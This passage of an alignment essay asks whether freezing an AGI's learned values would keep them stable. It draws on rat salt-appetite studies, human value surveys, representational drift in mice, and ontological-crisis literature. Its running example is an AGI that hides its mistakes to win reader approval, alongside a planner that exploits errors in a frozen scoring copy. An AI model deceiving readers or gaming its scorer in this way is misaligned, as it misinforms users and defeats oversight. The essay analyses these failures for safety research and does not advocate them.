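A learner that only stores a value for each cue could not do this. If the lever's stored value is −1, the salt water is now worth +1 and α is 0.1, the stored value needs seven pleasant tastes to rise above zero, and these rats had had none. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain works out how attractive a cue is each time the animal meets it, by combining what the cue predicts with the present state of the body. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) had already put this idea into equations and applied it to salt. Some evidence for it comes from the brains of another set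 of rats. The researchers measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, and found by far the largest increase in parts of the nucleus accumbens when rats were both short of sodium and saw the lever. The shortage alone produced smaller increases, in fewer regions.

In Byrnes's model, innate circuits can overrule the critic. The model gives a similar explanation and suggests that the rats stored what the lever meant separately from how good it was. If a learned salt predictor outputs 0.95, and innate circuits multiply that by −1 when the body has enough sodium and by +1 when it doesn't, the lever's value can go from −0.95 one day to +0.95 the next without any learned weight changing.

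Freezing the learned weights would therefore not freeze preferences that depend on bodily state, which are common. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* mentions that food is more pleasant to a hungry animal, water to a thirsty one and warmth to a cold one, and that the cues for these rewards become more attractive too. A machine could have similar preferences if its designers let the reward function depend on something like battery charge and let innate circuits override the critic. Tests in ordinary conditions would not reveal what it would want in an unfamiliar state, so the designers would have to examine the circuits that combine the state with the critic's prediction. Similarly, the rats' behavior in their first 50 encounters with the salt lever gave no sign that they would later chew it.

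Some preferences follow the body less directly. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to contradict it. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing just as much when full, unless they had already eaten that food while full and found it less enjoyable. The salt lever was a signal that the rat could only react to, whereas rats pressed the food lever to get food. One plausible explanation is that innate circuits respond directly to a signal of salt, but a rat deciding whether to work for food relies on a stored estimate of how good the food is, which changes only with experience.

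If so, freezing value learning would stop one kind of preference from changing but not the other. The rat's reaction to the salt lever would still flip with its sodium level. The rat working for food would keep pressing even when full, because it could never learn that the food is less enjoyable when it isn't hungry.

### How stable people's values are

Animal experiments follow one preference for weeks or months. To study how people's values change over years, sociologists use panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions repeatedly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a large American survey, in panels that ran between 2006 and 2014.

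They compared two accounts of how adults change. In the *active updating* account, people revise their views when they meet new information, and the revisions last. In the *settled dispositions* account, people form their views early in life, and their later answers only fluctuate around those views. Three interviews are enough to tell the accounts apart. Suppose a man rates the importance of helping strangers as 3 out of 7 in the first interview and 5 in the second. If he has changed his mind, the best guess for the third interview is 5. If his view is settled, both answers are noisy measurements of the same view, and the best guess is 4.

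Kiley and Vaisey describe a complex pattern that fits settled dispositions somewhat better than active updating. Lasting change was somewhat more common among young people, and it more often concerned public behaviour or prominent issues than private attitudes. A later analysis applied a different statistical method to more than 500 questions from the same survey and found stronger evidence that most answers reflect views people settled before adulthood.

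Panels that last only a few years may miss slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panel studies and found strong evidence that people's attitudes and values keep changing in lasting ways throughout life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuated a good deal from year to year.

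The two findings are compatible. Suppose a person's answers fluctuate by about 1 point from year to year, while the underlying view also takes a random, lasting step of about 0.15 points each year. After four years the view has typically moved 0.3 points, which is hard to see behind the fluctuations. After thirty years it has typically moved about 0.8 points, nearly as much as the answers fluctuate.

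Psychologists have also tracked *basic values*, broad priorities such as security, achievement and benevolence. Shalom Schwartz arranged these in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2009) questioned several groups repeatedly over periods of up to two years. When one value became more important to a person, neighbouring values tended to rise slightly and opposing values tended to fall. If values are linked this way, it would be difficult to protect one while leaving the others free to change. For example, if the values opposed to security became less important, security would become more important relative to them.

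Surveys only indirectly measure values if we take values to be a critic's learned estimates. Many of the questions concern beliefs about society or a person's behaviour, and people may report the priorities they would like to have. Stable answers also don't show that adults have a low learning rate, because a critic's estimates don't change when its predictions are accurate, and most adults keep much the same work, friends and neighbourhood between interviews. Bardi and colleagues found that people who had experienced more major life events changed their values more, which suggests that some of the stability in the panels comes from stable lives.

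## Representational drift and the values attached to moving codes

*Representational drift* is a gradual change in the set of neurons that encode something, while the thing itself and the animal's behaviour towards it stay the same. For example, a person can like the same café for decades, but the neurons that respond to it may change within weeks. Neuroscientists have recorded drift in several parts of the mouse brain. It is a problem for freezing an agent's values, because a frozen readout keeps applying the same weights after the representation has changed.

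### What a moving code does to a fixed readout

Suppose two neurons encode the smell of baking. At first only the first neuron fires, so φ = (1, 0). If the readout's weights are w = (2, 0), the smell's value is V = w·φ = 2. The table shows what happens to V if the code changes while the weights stay fixed.

| Change in the code | φ | V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Rotates by 60 degrees | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
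| Rotates by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Second neuron starts firing, first stays the same | (1, 0.87) | 2 |

After a rotation of 90 degrees, the second neuron fires as strongly as the first one did, so the woman on Mill Street smells baking as clearly as before, but the smell no longer attracts her. In the last row the code has also changed a lot, but the value stays the same because the readout gives the second neuron no weight.

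A fixed readout therefore works only if the code stays fixed or drifts in directions that the readout ignores. If neither is true in the brain, its readout has to keep learning.

### Two recordings that lasted a month

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White walls at the start meant the reward was on the left, and black walls meant it was on the right. Almost every day for a month, the researchers imaged the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps turn what an animal sees into what it does. The mice performed at a steady, expert level throughout. When they silenced the area in other mice, success fell from about 85% to just above chance, so the task seems to depend on it.

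On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons fired differently enough on the two types of trial to predict the trial type. Only about 2% did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had followed the task predictably was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than to have kept it. The population's overall activity and the amount of information it carried about the task stayed similar from day to day.

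Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, spent 32 days following 379 neurons in six mice, all in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. They presented a set of four or eight odours every eight days. Only 2.8% of the neurons responded steadily to the odours throughout. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, a kind of fixed readout, on the first day's activity to identify the odours. By day 32 its accuracy was close to chance.

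Schoonover and colleagues estimated that an odour's code turned by about one degree a day towards 90 degrees, where the new pattern is no more similar to the old one than an unrelated pattern. Codes for odours that the mice smelled every day turned more slowly, by 0.4 degrees a day compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. Once the daily exposure stopped, the codes for the familiar odours drifted as fast as the rest.

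With a frozen readout, this difference would distort the agent's preferences in favor of whatever it met most often, without any new reward or any change in its weights. If those rates held for 60 days, a familiar code would turn by 24 degrees and an unfamiliar one by 54. If two smells both started with a value of 2, the familiar one would end up at 1.8 and the unfamiliar one at 1.2.

Drift also depends on the brain region and on what the animal perceives. The olfactory bulb, which passes smell signals to the piriform cortex, keeps a relatively stable code over months, according to *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*. In the mouse visual cortex, responses to moving stripes stayed stable for weeks while responses to natural films changed considerably, according to *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*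 (2024).

### Whether behaviour explains the drift

Neurons in sensory areas also respond to how alert an animal is and whether it is running. If alertness or running changes between recordings, a stable code can seem to drift. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) reanalysed public recordings that other researchers had used to document drift in the mouse visual cortex. The mice watched the same 30-second film many times, in two blocks more than an hour apart.

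The neurons' responses differed most between the blocks in mice whose pupil size, a sign of alertness, had changed most, and stayed fairly stable in mice whose pupils hardly changed. Sadeh and Clopath conclude that the passage of time by itself contributed little to these differences. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* mentions recordings from freely flying bats as another case where behaviour could account for apparent drift.

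The film blocks came from a single session, so they can't show what happens over weeks. Evidence from longer recordings mostly suggests that changes in behaviour don't explain drift. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* measured how neurons' preferred orientations changed over several days. Excluding the half of these changes that behaviour could have affected most left the drift nearly the same. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* compared changes in activity at each position in a maze with changes in how the mice moved there. If behaviour had caused the drift, the drift should have been strongest where behaviour changed most, but it was even along the maze.

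Alertness also does not easily explain Schoonover and colleagues' results on familiarity. In the same session, the same neurons' responses had drifted less for familiar odours than for unfamiliar ones, and a general change in the mouse's state should have affected both. Behaviour probably accounts for a good part of the change in neural responses over hours and a smaller part over weeks.

### Codes for value

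The parietal neurons in one month-long study encoded places and choices, and the piriform neurons in the other encoded odours, so neither study recorded a code for value itself. Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023) looked for one directly in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*. They taught mice that some odours always led to a reward, some did half the time and some never did. Each mouse learned two sets of three odours, so the researchers could distinguish neurons that responded to an odour's value from neurons that responded to the odour itself.

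Recordings of 5,332 neurons in five mice showed value cells in every region sampled, including the striatum. These cells encoded the values of different odours on one scale. A decoder trained on their activity could estimate the value of an odour absent from its training data, as a general readout of value would have to.

To test stability, Ottenheimer and colleagues imaged the prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal cortex, in another eight mice. They tracked 371 neurons across all three sessions with the first set of odours. A model of each neuron's activity in the third session predicted its activity in the first two far better than chance. In five of the mice, the coding carried over to the second set of odours, which the mice had learned on separate days.

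This is good evidence that a value code can hold for several days. It doesn't conflict with the month-long recordings, because the parietal code also kept much of its information for a week. Ottenheimer and colleagues cite earlier studies that found stable coding of odour associations in the orbitofrontal cortex and others that found drift in the frontal cortex.

The best evidence for a longer-lasting value signal comes from the tail of the monkey caudate, where neurons still distinguished good patterns from bad ones after more than 100 days. But electrodes usually sample different neurons on different days, so the result would look the same if the signal had moved to different neurons.

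The amygdala's code for a cue changes as the animal learns about it. *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* describes how Grewe and colleagues followed more than a hundred amygdala neurons in mice through six days of fear learning and extinction. After the mice learned that a cue predicted a shock, the activity evoked by the cue came to resemble the activity evoked by the shock. This change came from new learning, so it isn't drift. But it shows that learning can store a change of value in φ as well as in w, so freezing w would not have stopped the change.

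Schoonover and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the problem of frozen values. In a single session, five mice smelled one odour eight times with a foot shock and another eight times without. Over the following weeks, the mice kept retreating from the odour paired with the shock but not from others. The code for that odour in the piriform cortex rotated by 1.2 degrees a day, compared with 1.0 for neutral odours, a difference that could easily be chance. The fear lasted even as the code changed, and giving the odour a strong value did not stabilise its code.

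The mice may have attached their fear to a code that doesn't drift, since the olfactory bulb also sends signals directly to other regions, including part of the amygdala. Or the fear may depend on the piriform cortex through a readout that keeps adjusting. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Drift that a readout can ignore

Driscoll and colleagues found some support for the idea that drift leaves the readout mostly intact. They trained a decoder on one day's activity and tested it on later days. Its accuracy fell with time but stayed above chance, and it was higher when the decoder used more neurons. The decoder kept working because neurons that stopped distinguishing the two kinds of trial mostly did not develop the opposite preference. Only about 5% switched preference. A readout that relies on a hundred neurons and loses the contribution of ten gets a weaker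 signal, but the signal still indicates the correct kind of trial.

A value can stay nearly constant while the neural code drifts, even if no mechanism steers the drift. A readout uses one direction in the space of activity patterns, and with many neurons a random change lies almost entirely in other directions. For example, suppose 1,000 neurons encode a smell with a pattern of length 1, and each day the pattern moves by 0.1 in a random direction. After 100 days it has typically moved a distance of 1, equal to its own length, but only about 0.03 along the readout direction. If the readout vector has length 2, the value changes by about 0.06.

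This protection is weaker if the brain keeps total activity constant, as the parietal recordings suggest it roughly does. If the brain scales the pattern back to length 1 each day, the pattern's component along the readout shrinks by about half a per cent a day. After 100 days the code has turned by about 53 degrees and the value has fallen from 2 to 1.2.

A choice between left and right can still be correct after this drift because it depends only on the sign of the signal, but a comparison of values may not be. If the café was worth 2 and the bakery 1.5, and only the café's code drifted, the woman would now prefer the bakery.

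In 2020 Michael Rule and colleagues reanalysed the parietal recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*. They found that drift disrupted a fixed readout much less than chance would predict, but part of the drift still steadily degraded the readout. The amount of synaptic change needed to compensate was within what real neurons could manage. Driscoll and colleagues also thought that a readout would have to adapt to read the population as well as possible.

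### Readouts that keep learning

A readout that adapts to drift needs an error signal, and the most familiar one is the TD error, δ. If drift has lowered the value read out for the smell of baking from 2 to 1.9 and the bun is as good as ever, δ is positive and raises the weights on the neurons that now encode the smell. The corrections are small when the woman visits often.

Using reward to correct the readout for drift brings back over-updating, because the same signal also pulls the readout towards the reward function. Suppose the value that an AGI assigns to honest reports falls from 0.8 to 0.7. This could happen because the code moved or because staff began to approve fewer honest reports. In either case, the critic adjusts its weights to match the approval it gets. If designers set the critic's learning rate α to zero to keep the AGI from learning to hide mistakes, they would also stop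 it from correcting for drift.

Replay can train the readout without new rewards. As in dark experience replay, the agent stores old experiences with its original outputs, in this case values, and keeps training the readout to reproduce them. Schoonover and colleagues mention offline replay as a way for brain regions that receive the piriform code to keep up with it. For an artificial agent, the stored values could date from a time when designers trusted them. The store has to contain the original pictures or text, because a stored activity pattern would be in the old code, which the network no longer uses.

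Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary showed in *Self-healing codes* (2022) that a readout can also track a drifting code with no outside error signal. In their model, the readout neuron uses its own output as the training signal. It strengthens connections from neurons that are active when it is, while homeostasis keeps its overall activity at its usual level.

Suppose a readout neuron gets a signal of 1 from each of ten neurons through weights of 0.2, so its output is 2. One of the ten stops responding to the smell, and a new neuron with a weight of zero starts responding. The output drops to 1.8. The readout neuron is still firing strongly, so the new neuron's weight grows, and homeostasis brings the output back to 2. After enough such replacements, none of the original ten may be left, but the output is still 2. If all ten had changed at once, the output would have been 0, and there would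 have been no activity in the readout neuron to learn from. The method therefore needs a redundant code that changes gradually.

A readout that corrects itself to follow a drifting code needs regular practice. Driscoll and colleagues expected an animal to lose learned associations that it doesn't use, because the code would keep changing while the readout stayed the same. Such a readout also has no outside standard, so small errors in one day's correction become part of the next day's target. Rule and O'Leary proposed that a group of readout neurons could partly correct one another through feedback. A designer would have to add some fixed reference to prevent slow value drift over years.

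| What corrects the readout | What it requires | Main risk for frozen values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD error | Continuing rewards | Values follow flaws in the reward function |
| Replay with stored values | Original examples and trusted values | Values missing from the store can fade |
| The readout's own output | Gradual drift, redundancy and regular use | Small errors build up |

### What it costs to hold a code still

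Designers could try to prevent drift instead of repairing the readout, but some theories suggest that this would interfere with learning. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes several theories in which continuing plasticity causes drift, including one in which storing new memories unavoidably causes it. The parietal recordings only partly fit these theories. When mice learned a third and a fourth wall pattern, the code changed faster within a session but did not drift faster from day to day. Neurons that responded to the new patterns were also more likely than others to have responded recently to the familiar ones.

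Researchers can test the idea more directly in artificial networks. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image classifiers on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five kinds of picture. After every task, they showed each classifier the same pictures from the first task and measured how its internal activity had changed. They compared ordinary training with three methods that protect old knowledge.

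Elastic weight consolidation kept the code for the old pictures almost frozen, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Replaying 300 stored pictures of each kind preserved performance on the old tasks best, and the network kept learning new ones while its code drifted steadily. Learning without forgetting, which keeps the network's outputs stable, produced an intermediate amount of drift.

The second set of networks learned 18 short tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction and then responding to it. With replay, these networks scored at least 95% on almost every task they had learned so far. But by the end, the activity for the first task had a correlation of only 0.59 with its original form. The timing of single units' responses changed more than their average activity.

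These comparisons don't isolate the effect of drift, because the methods also differed in how well they retained old tasks and learned new ones. Si and Qin therefore ran replay again with an added penalty for moving the first task's code away from its original form. As they raised the penalty, the code drifted less and the network still did well on the first task, but it learned new tasks less accurately. They caution that the penalty might restrict learning in ways unrelated to drift, and that a better method might reduce drift with less harm to new learning.

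Much of the drift in the image networks preserved the relations between pictures. Pictures with similar codes early on tended to have similar codes later, as if the whole arrangement had partly rotated. The values from a frozen readout would still change, because rotating every code by 60 degrees keeps all the similarities but lowers the value in the first example from 2 to 1. Preserved relations do make repair easier, since a readout that rotated along with the codes would give the same values as before. In the piriform cortex, Schoonover and colleagues found that even the relations between odours changed over time.

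The readout in Si and Qin's networks was never fixed. Under replay, this final layer kept training on labelled examples from the old tasks, so the study doesn't show that a frozen readout could keep working despite drift.

### Freezing values instead of weights

Fixed value parameters do not keep encoding the same values when the agent's representation keeps learning freely. Designers can prevent this by holding the representation fixed, but Si and Qin's results suggest that doing so could reduce the agent's ability to learn. The alternative is to fix the values of particular situations and let the weights change to preserve them.

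Protecting only a value constrains the network less than Si and Qin's penalty, which held the whole activity pattern for each old picture fixed in two parts of the network. Only one number per situation, w·φ, has to stay the same, so the pattern can change in any way that preserves it. Learning without forgetting constrains outputs in a similar way, and it let Si and Qin's networks keep learning. In the chatbot tests, methods that checked a model's behaviour on stored examples also preserved refusals better than elastic weight consolidation did. None of these experiments used a critic, so it is still unknown how much protecting values this way would limit other learning.

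An engineer could recalculate the readout after each update to the network, which a brain can't do. A readout with 1,000 weights needs about 1,000 sufficiently different examples to determine every weight, or fewer if the code drifts in only a few directions. But as with elastic weight consolidation, the examples would protect a value about rare dangers only if the designers included such dangers. The designers would also have to run the examples through the network for as long as it kept learning.

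## Fixed values when concepts change

A readout that tracks a moving code can keep an agent's values steady through drift, but it doesn't help when the code stays still and the agent learns something new about the world. Suppose the woman on Mill Street likes home-made food and then learns that the café bakes its buns from factory dough. The same neurons may still encode "home-made", and she may like home-made food just as much, but it is no longer clear whether the buns count as home-made. This is *concept change*, a change in what a concept covers as the agent learns more.

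*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a *grounding function* from an agent's *value system*. The grounding function scores how well each thing accords with each value, such as honesty, and the value system uses those scores to rank things overall. Freezing the readout fixes how much each value counts, but new knowledge can still change the scores.

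### A concept that splits in two

Suppose that in the report-writing AGI's early experience, every reader who approved of a report was also well informed and content. One feature in its world model, "pleased reader", was enough to represent all three. The critic gave that feature a weight of 10, and the designers froze the critic.

Later the AGI learns that a reader's approval doesn't always match whether she is well served, meaning well informed and content. When it hides a mistake, she approves but is misinformed. When it admits one, she may disapprove of the report, although she knows where her project stands and is content. The world model now needs two features, "approves" and "well served".

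The early experience doesn't determine how to divide the weight of 10 between the two features. They were always present or absent together, so any two weights that add up to 10 give every early report its old value. Replaying old examples with trusted values can repair a readout after drift, but it doesn't help here because all these pairs of weights fit those examples. What the AGI wants therefore depends on how its designers made the world model add features.

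| What happens to the features | Weight on "approves" | Weight on "well served" | Value of hiding a mistake | Value of admitting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old feature comes to mean "approves", new one starts at zero | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Old feature comes to mean "well served", new one starts at zero | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two new features share the old weight | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two new features start at zero, old one falls out of use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

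If the old feature keeps its weight, the AGI follows whichever half of the original concept that feature ends up tracking. This would probably be the reader's approval, because that shows immediately in her reply, while it may take months to find out whether she was well informed.

Sharing the weight makes the AGI follow both halves, but a large amount of one half can make up for the absence of the other. If the AGI finds a way to raise approval to a strength of 3 while leaving the reader misinformed, that plan scores 15, higher than the 10 for an honest report that pleases her.

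If both new features start at zero, the AGI becomes indifferent to its readers. Byrnes lists indifference as one possible result of freezing a value, along with forming a preference almost at random and disliking every option so much that the AGI does nothing. Indifference would also make a cap on minor values ineffective. No two plans would differ on the important value, so the minor values would decide every choice.

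*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models follow the moral value or the surface feature when a concept that combines them splits. Each model read 5 to 40 choices by an imaginary user in which the value and the feature always went together. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally to one that was fair and wrote informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant that wrote informally or a fair one that wrote formally.

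Nine models from 2024 and 2025 chose according to the underlying value only 30% of the time on average, and all scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Extra examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Telling the models to follow that value raised the average only to 33%. The cause is unclear, but the models did well when researchers named the values behind the choices, so the models seem to have had trouble working out which value was involved.

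The test is a limited guide to frozen critics. The models predicted a user's choices from examples in a prompt, without being trained on those choices. The choices also fitted the surface feature as well as they fitted the value, so neither prediction was strictly wrong. Still, these results don't support a designer's expectation that a learner will settle on the deeper half of a split concept.

### Translating a goal into a new model

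The formula V = w·φ assumes a fixed list of features. So does *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which models what a person cares about as a finite set of features with a fixed degree of liking for each. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) asks what an agent should do when the list changes. An *ontology* is the set of states or things that a model of the world contains. An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one.

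De Blanc's solution is to translate. Let U₀ be the agent's *utility function*, which gives each state s₀ of the old model a number for how desirable it is. If a map gives each state s₁ of the new model a probability of corresponding to each old state, the agent can value a new state at

U₁(s₁) = Σ P(s₀ | s₁) U₀(s₀)

where the sum runs over the old states. To choose the map, de Blanc also uses a second map in the opposite direction and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. The agent takes a state of the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts there what some action will do, and translates the prediction back. The best pair of maps brings these predictions as close as possible to the new model's own, in both directions, and also matches what each model expects the agent to see.

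His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. A computer search for the best maps matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle square with the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

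The method would be less convincing if the goal had been to stand in the second square. The same map would then give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, and it is hard to see why the middle square should be worth half. The corridor is an easy case, and *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes people who discuss the subject for usually picking examples with a fairly obvious answer.

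The method settles the split among the AGI's readers by how closely each new kind of reader resembles an old one. If the map gives a misled reader a probability p of being an old "pleased reader", she is worth 10p. A reader who doesn't know about a mistake thanks the AGI, comes back with more work and asks few questions, much as a satisfied reader did, so a map that preserves predictions would make p high. States that are nearly the same for prediction can still differ greatly in what matters to the designers.

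De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He thought the problem worth solving because an agent that can never change its ontology is "not a very powerful agent". He also rejected defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs. Those inputs keep their meaning, but the agent may try to manipulate them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes a related proposal to define the agent's goal in terms of its learned model of the environment, so that the agent has no reason to deceive itself with false inputs.

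### How people live with outdated concepts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and ethics, applied the idea to people in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). He imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house, using a world model that contains coins, sofas and pets. When a prankster replaces that model with one based on particle physics, the robot's utility function has no coins to evaluate, and the robot crashes.

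In everyday thinking, people divide the world into themselves, other people and mere matter, and treat someone's pain as a label attached to that person. Physics contains no such labels. According to Dai, people rarely translate their values into physical terms. They keep their everyday model and values, and use physics only to make predictions. A doctor can learn about nerve cells without deciding which patterns of particles amount to suffering. Dai calls this approach clever, but he doubts that it would work in a future where one person might have a vast number of copies, or where many minds had merged into one.

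He also considers that no good translation may exist, because evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly. One reader thought instead that far too many exist. If the robot only has to keep collecting change in an ordinary house, countless new goals will meet that requirement, just as countless pairs of weights fit the AGI's early reports.

People disagree about how often anyone faces such a crisis. The *ontological crisis* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. Dai disagrees because a world without God still contains oneself, other people and matter. Another reader pointed out that learning about atoms hadn't made it harder to eat apples. When asked for a case that causes trouble today, one participant named the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain that matters morally.

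### Words that mean "good"

Plans to install a value such as "human flourishing" in an AGI rely on the concept extending sensibly to new situations. Byrnes thinks people overrate how well such concepts extend, because words like "flourishing", "helpfulness" and "human values" largely mean "good". For example, the same spending habits can be called "thrifty" or "stingy", depending mostly on whether the speaker approves.

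Suppose someone asks a woman whether people would flourish if they could switch off grief with a pill. She imagines it from several angles and notices how she feels each time. If it seems good on the whole, she says that they would flourish. Her concept of flourishing appears to handle the new case well because she has consulted her innate reactions. An AGI without those reactions has only the associations it learned, so its answer could be badly wrong in ways that she wouldn't expect.

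In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes makes a similar argument about manipulation. People call an attempt to change someone's mind "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. They also see a choice as a person's own if it seems to originate in her free will, and as manipulated if it seems to originate in someone else's. Byrnes considers this idea of free will confused, since every choice has earlier causes. The better an observer understands those causes, the harder it is to say which choices are a person's own.

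An AGI with a frozen weight of −10 on manipulating people could lose its concept of manipulation by learning more psychology. If it concluded that every conversation manipulates people, it would stop talking to them, and if it concluded that nothing counts as manipulation, the weight would never apply.

This argument gives a good reason to distrust our intuitions about how a concept will extend, but it doesn't show that an AGI would extend it badly. Byrnes expects the mistakes to be blatant, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

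### Whether learned concepts are good enough

Some of Byrnes's readers replied that language models already judge strange moral cases well, although they have no innate social reactions. One suspected that Byrnes's own moral judgements after a day's reflection would be closer to those of Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 4 Opus than to most people's. Another argued that people learn much of their morality from culture and reasoning. Almost everyone accepted slavery for most of history, including many who saw the suffering every day, so innate compassion can't fully explain why people came to reject it.

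Byrnes answers that the strange cases aren't new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly new case would be as unfamiliar to it as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. He also argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a language model produces an output mainly because a person would have written it in similar circumstances, while a brain-like AGI would produce it because it served the AGI's plan. He therefore thinks good judgement in one is weak evidence about the other. The results of Ashkinaze and colleagues raise another doubt, because models that can apply a named value may still miss it when they have to infer it from choices.

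The Egyptian comparison also weakens Byrnes's argument. An ancient Egyptian who saw that we no longer worship Ra would probably conclude that human concepts had extended badly. If people's values change this much as they learn, it isn't clear what standard the AGI's concepts would have to meet.

Another reply is that some concepts are natural enough to survive new knowledge. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one model's concept must also be present in another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden quantities. A hidden quantity is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

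- *Mediation*: once the agent knows the quantity, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out the quantity.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Someone can estimate it from any one region of the container, and two distant regions have almost nothing else in common. If Bob explains the link between those regions by some quantity of his own, that quantity must contain everything they have in common, including the temperature, so Bob could calculate the temperature from it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this guarantee holds for natural latents and, without further assumptions, for nothing else. The guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

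The two agents could be the same AGI before and after it learns something. This helps with de Blanc's example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. If temperature is a natural latent and the new theory makes the same predictions about the two parts, the agent can still find temperature in the new theory.

But the guarantee doesn't cover the AGI's concept of a pleased reader. In its early model, "pleased reader" was a perfect natural latent between signs of approval and signs of being well served, because either was enough to infer the other and they had nothing else in common. The AGI then learned that one sometimes occurs without the other. Its old and new models now make different predictions, which violates the theorem's assumption. A concept can therefore look completely natural until a discovery shows that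 it combined two different things. Byrnes adds that an AGI judging a new technology has to judge the world that the technology would create, and the natural concepts of that world may differ from ours.

### Concepts that cannot shift

Designers could avoid the problem by giving the AGI only values that no discovery can make ambiguous, such as the mass of gold in a vault. This would not limit what the AGI learns. But Byrnes knows of no concept that would stay precise in any future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and help society withstand other, dangerous AGIs. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he thinks he could install some goals that are concrete or that the AGI can check immediately, such as pleasing people with its next answer. An AGI with that goal would try to be convincing, whether or not it was right.

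Defining looser concepts exactly can also limit what people learn from the AGI. Max Harms, who writes about AI alignment, suggested penalising an AI, as a stopgap, for changing what a person wants, compared with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that true information changes what people want. The penalty would give an AGI a reason not to tell a patient that her treatment doesn't work.

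### Freezing the concepts too

The most conservative remedy is to freeze the representation along with the values. If designers freeze the whole world model, the AGI can't learn anything new, including that approval and being well served can differ. If they freeze only the part that its values use, the rest can keep learning, but probably less well. Si and Qin's networks learned less well when a penalty held an early code in place.

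Designers could avoid that loss by keeping a frozen copy of the early network, with its readout, and using it only to score plans. The current world model would keep learning and describe each plan's expected result in pictures or text, which the frozen copy could take as input. This resembles Dai's account of how people use an old model for their values and a newer one for their predictions.

New knowledge would then help the AGI pursue its old goals but could never refine them. Even if the AGI knew that a reader was misinformed, the copy would still give her a high score if her thank-you note looked like the ones it had seen in training.

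The frozen copy would also be a fixed scoring rule, like the reward function, and a capable planner can exploit the copy's errors without any value learning. Suppose the copy wrongly gives the top score to one bad plan in every thousand. An AGI that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one of these bad plans, while an AGI that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one and will prefer it to nearly everything else. An AGI gets better at searching for plans as it learns, so frozen values become less safe over time.

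A frozen copy might be more useful as an alarm. If its score for a plan differed sharply from the score under the AGI's current concepts, the designers could examine the plan before the AGI carried it out. A plan to hide a mistake would set off the alarm if the old weight had been split between the two new features, because the copy would probably score the plan at 10 and the current readout would score it at 5. But if the old feature had come to mean "approves", both scores would be 10 and the alarm would not go off.

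## Whether values and knowledge can be separated

The first premise, that an agent stores or learns its values apart from its knowledge, could mean at least four things. One is that the designers can list which weights hold values and which hold knowledge. Another is that learning a fact doesn't change the agent's preferences. The first can be true without the second. For example, if the report-writing AGI learns that a reader can approve of a report and still be badly served, it may start to want something else even though its frozen weights haven't changed.

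### Four senses of separation

| Sense | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Different places | Can damage to one region remove values and spare knowledge? |
| Different parameters | Can someone list the connections that carry values, with none of them also carrying knowledge? |
| Different learning rules | Do different signals change values and knowledge? |
| Independent effects | Can one change while the other stays the same? |

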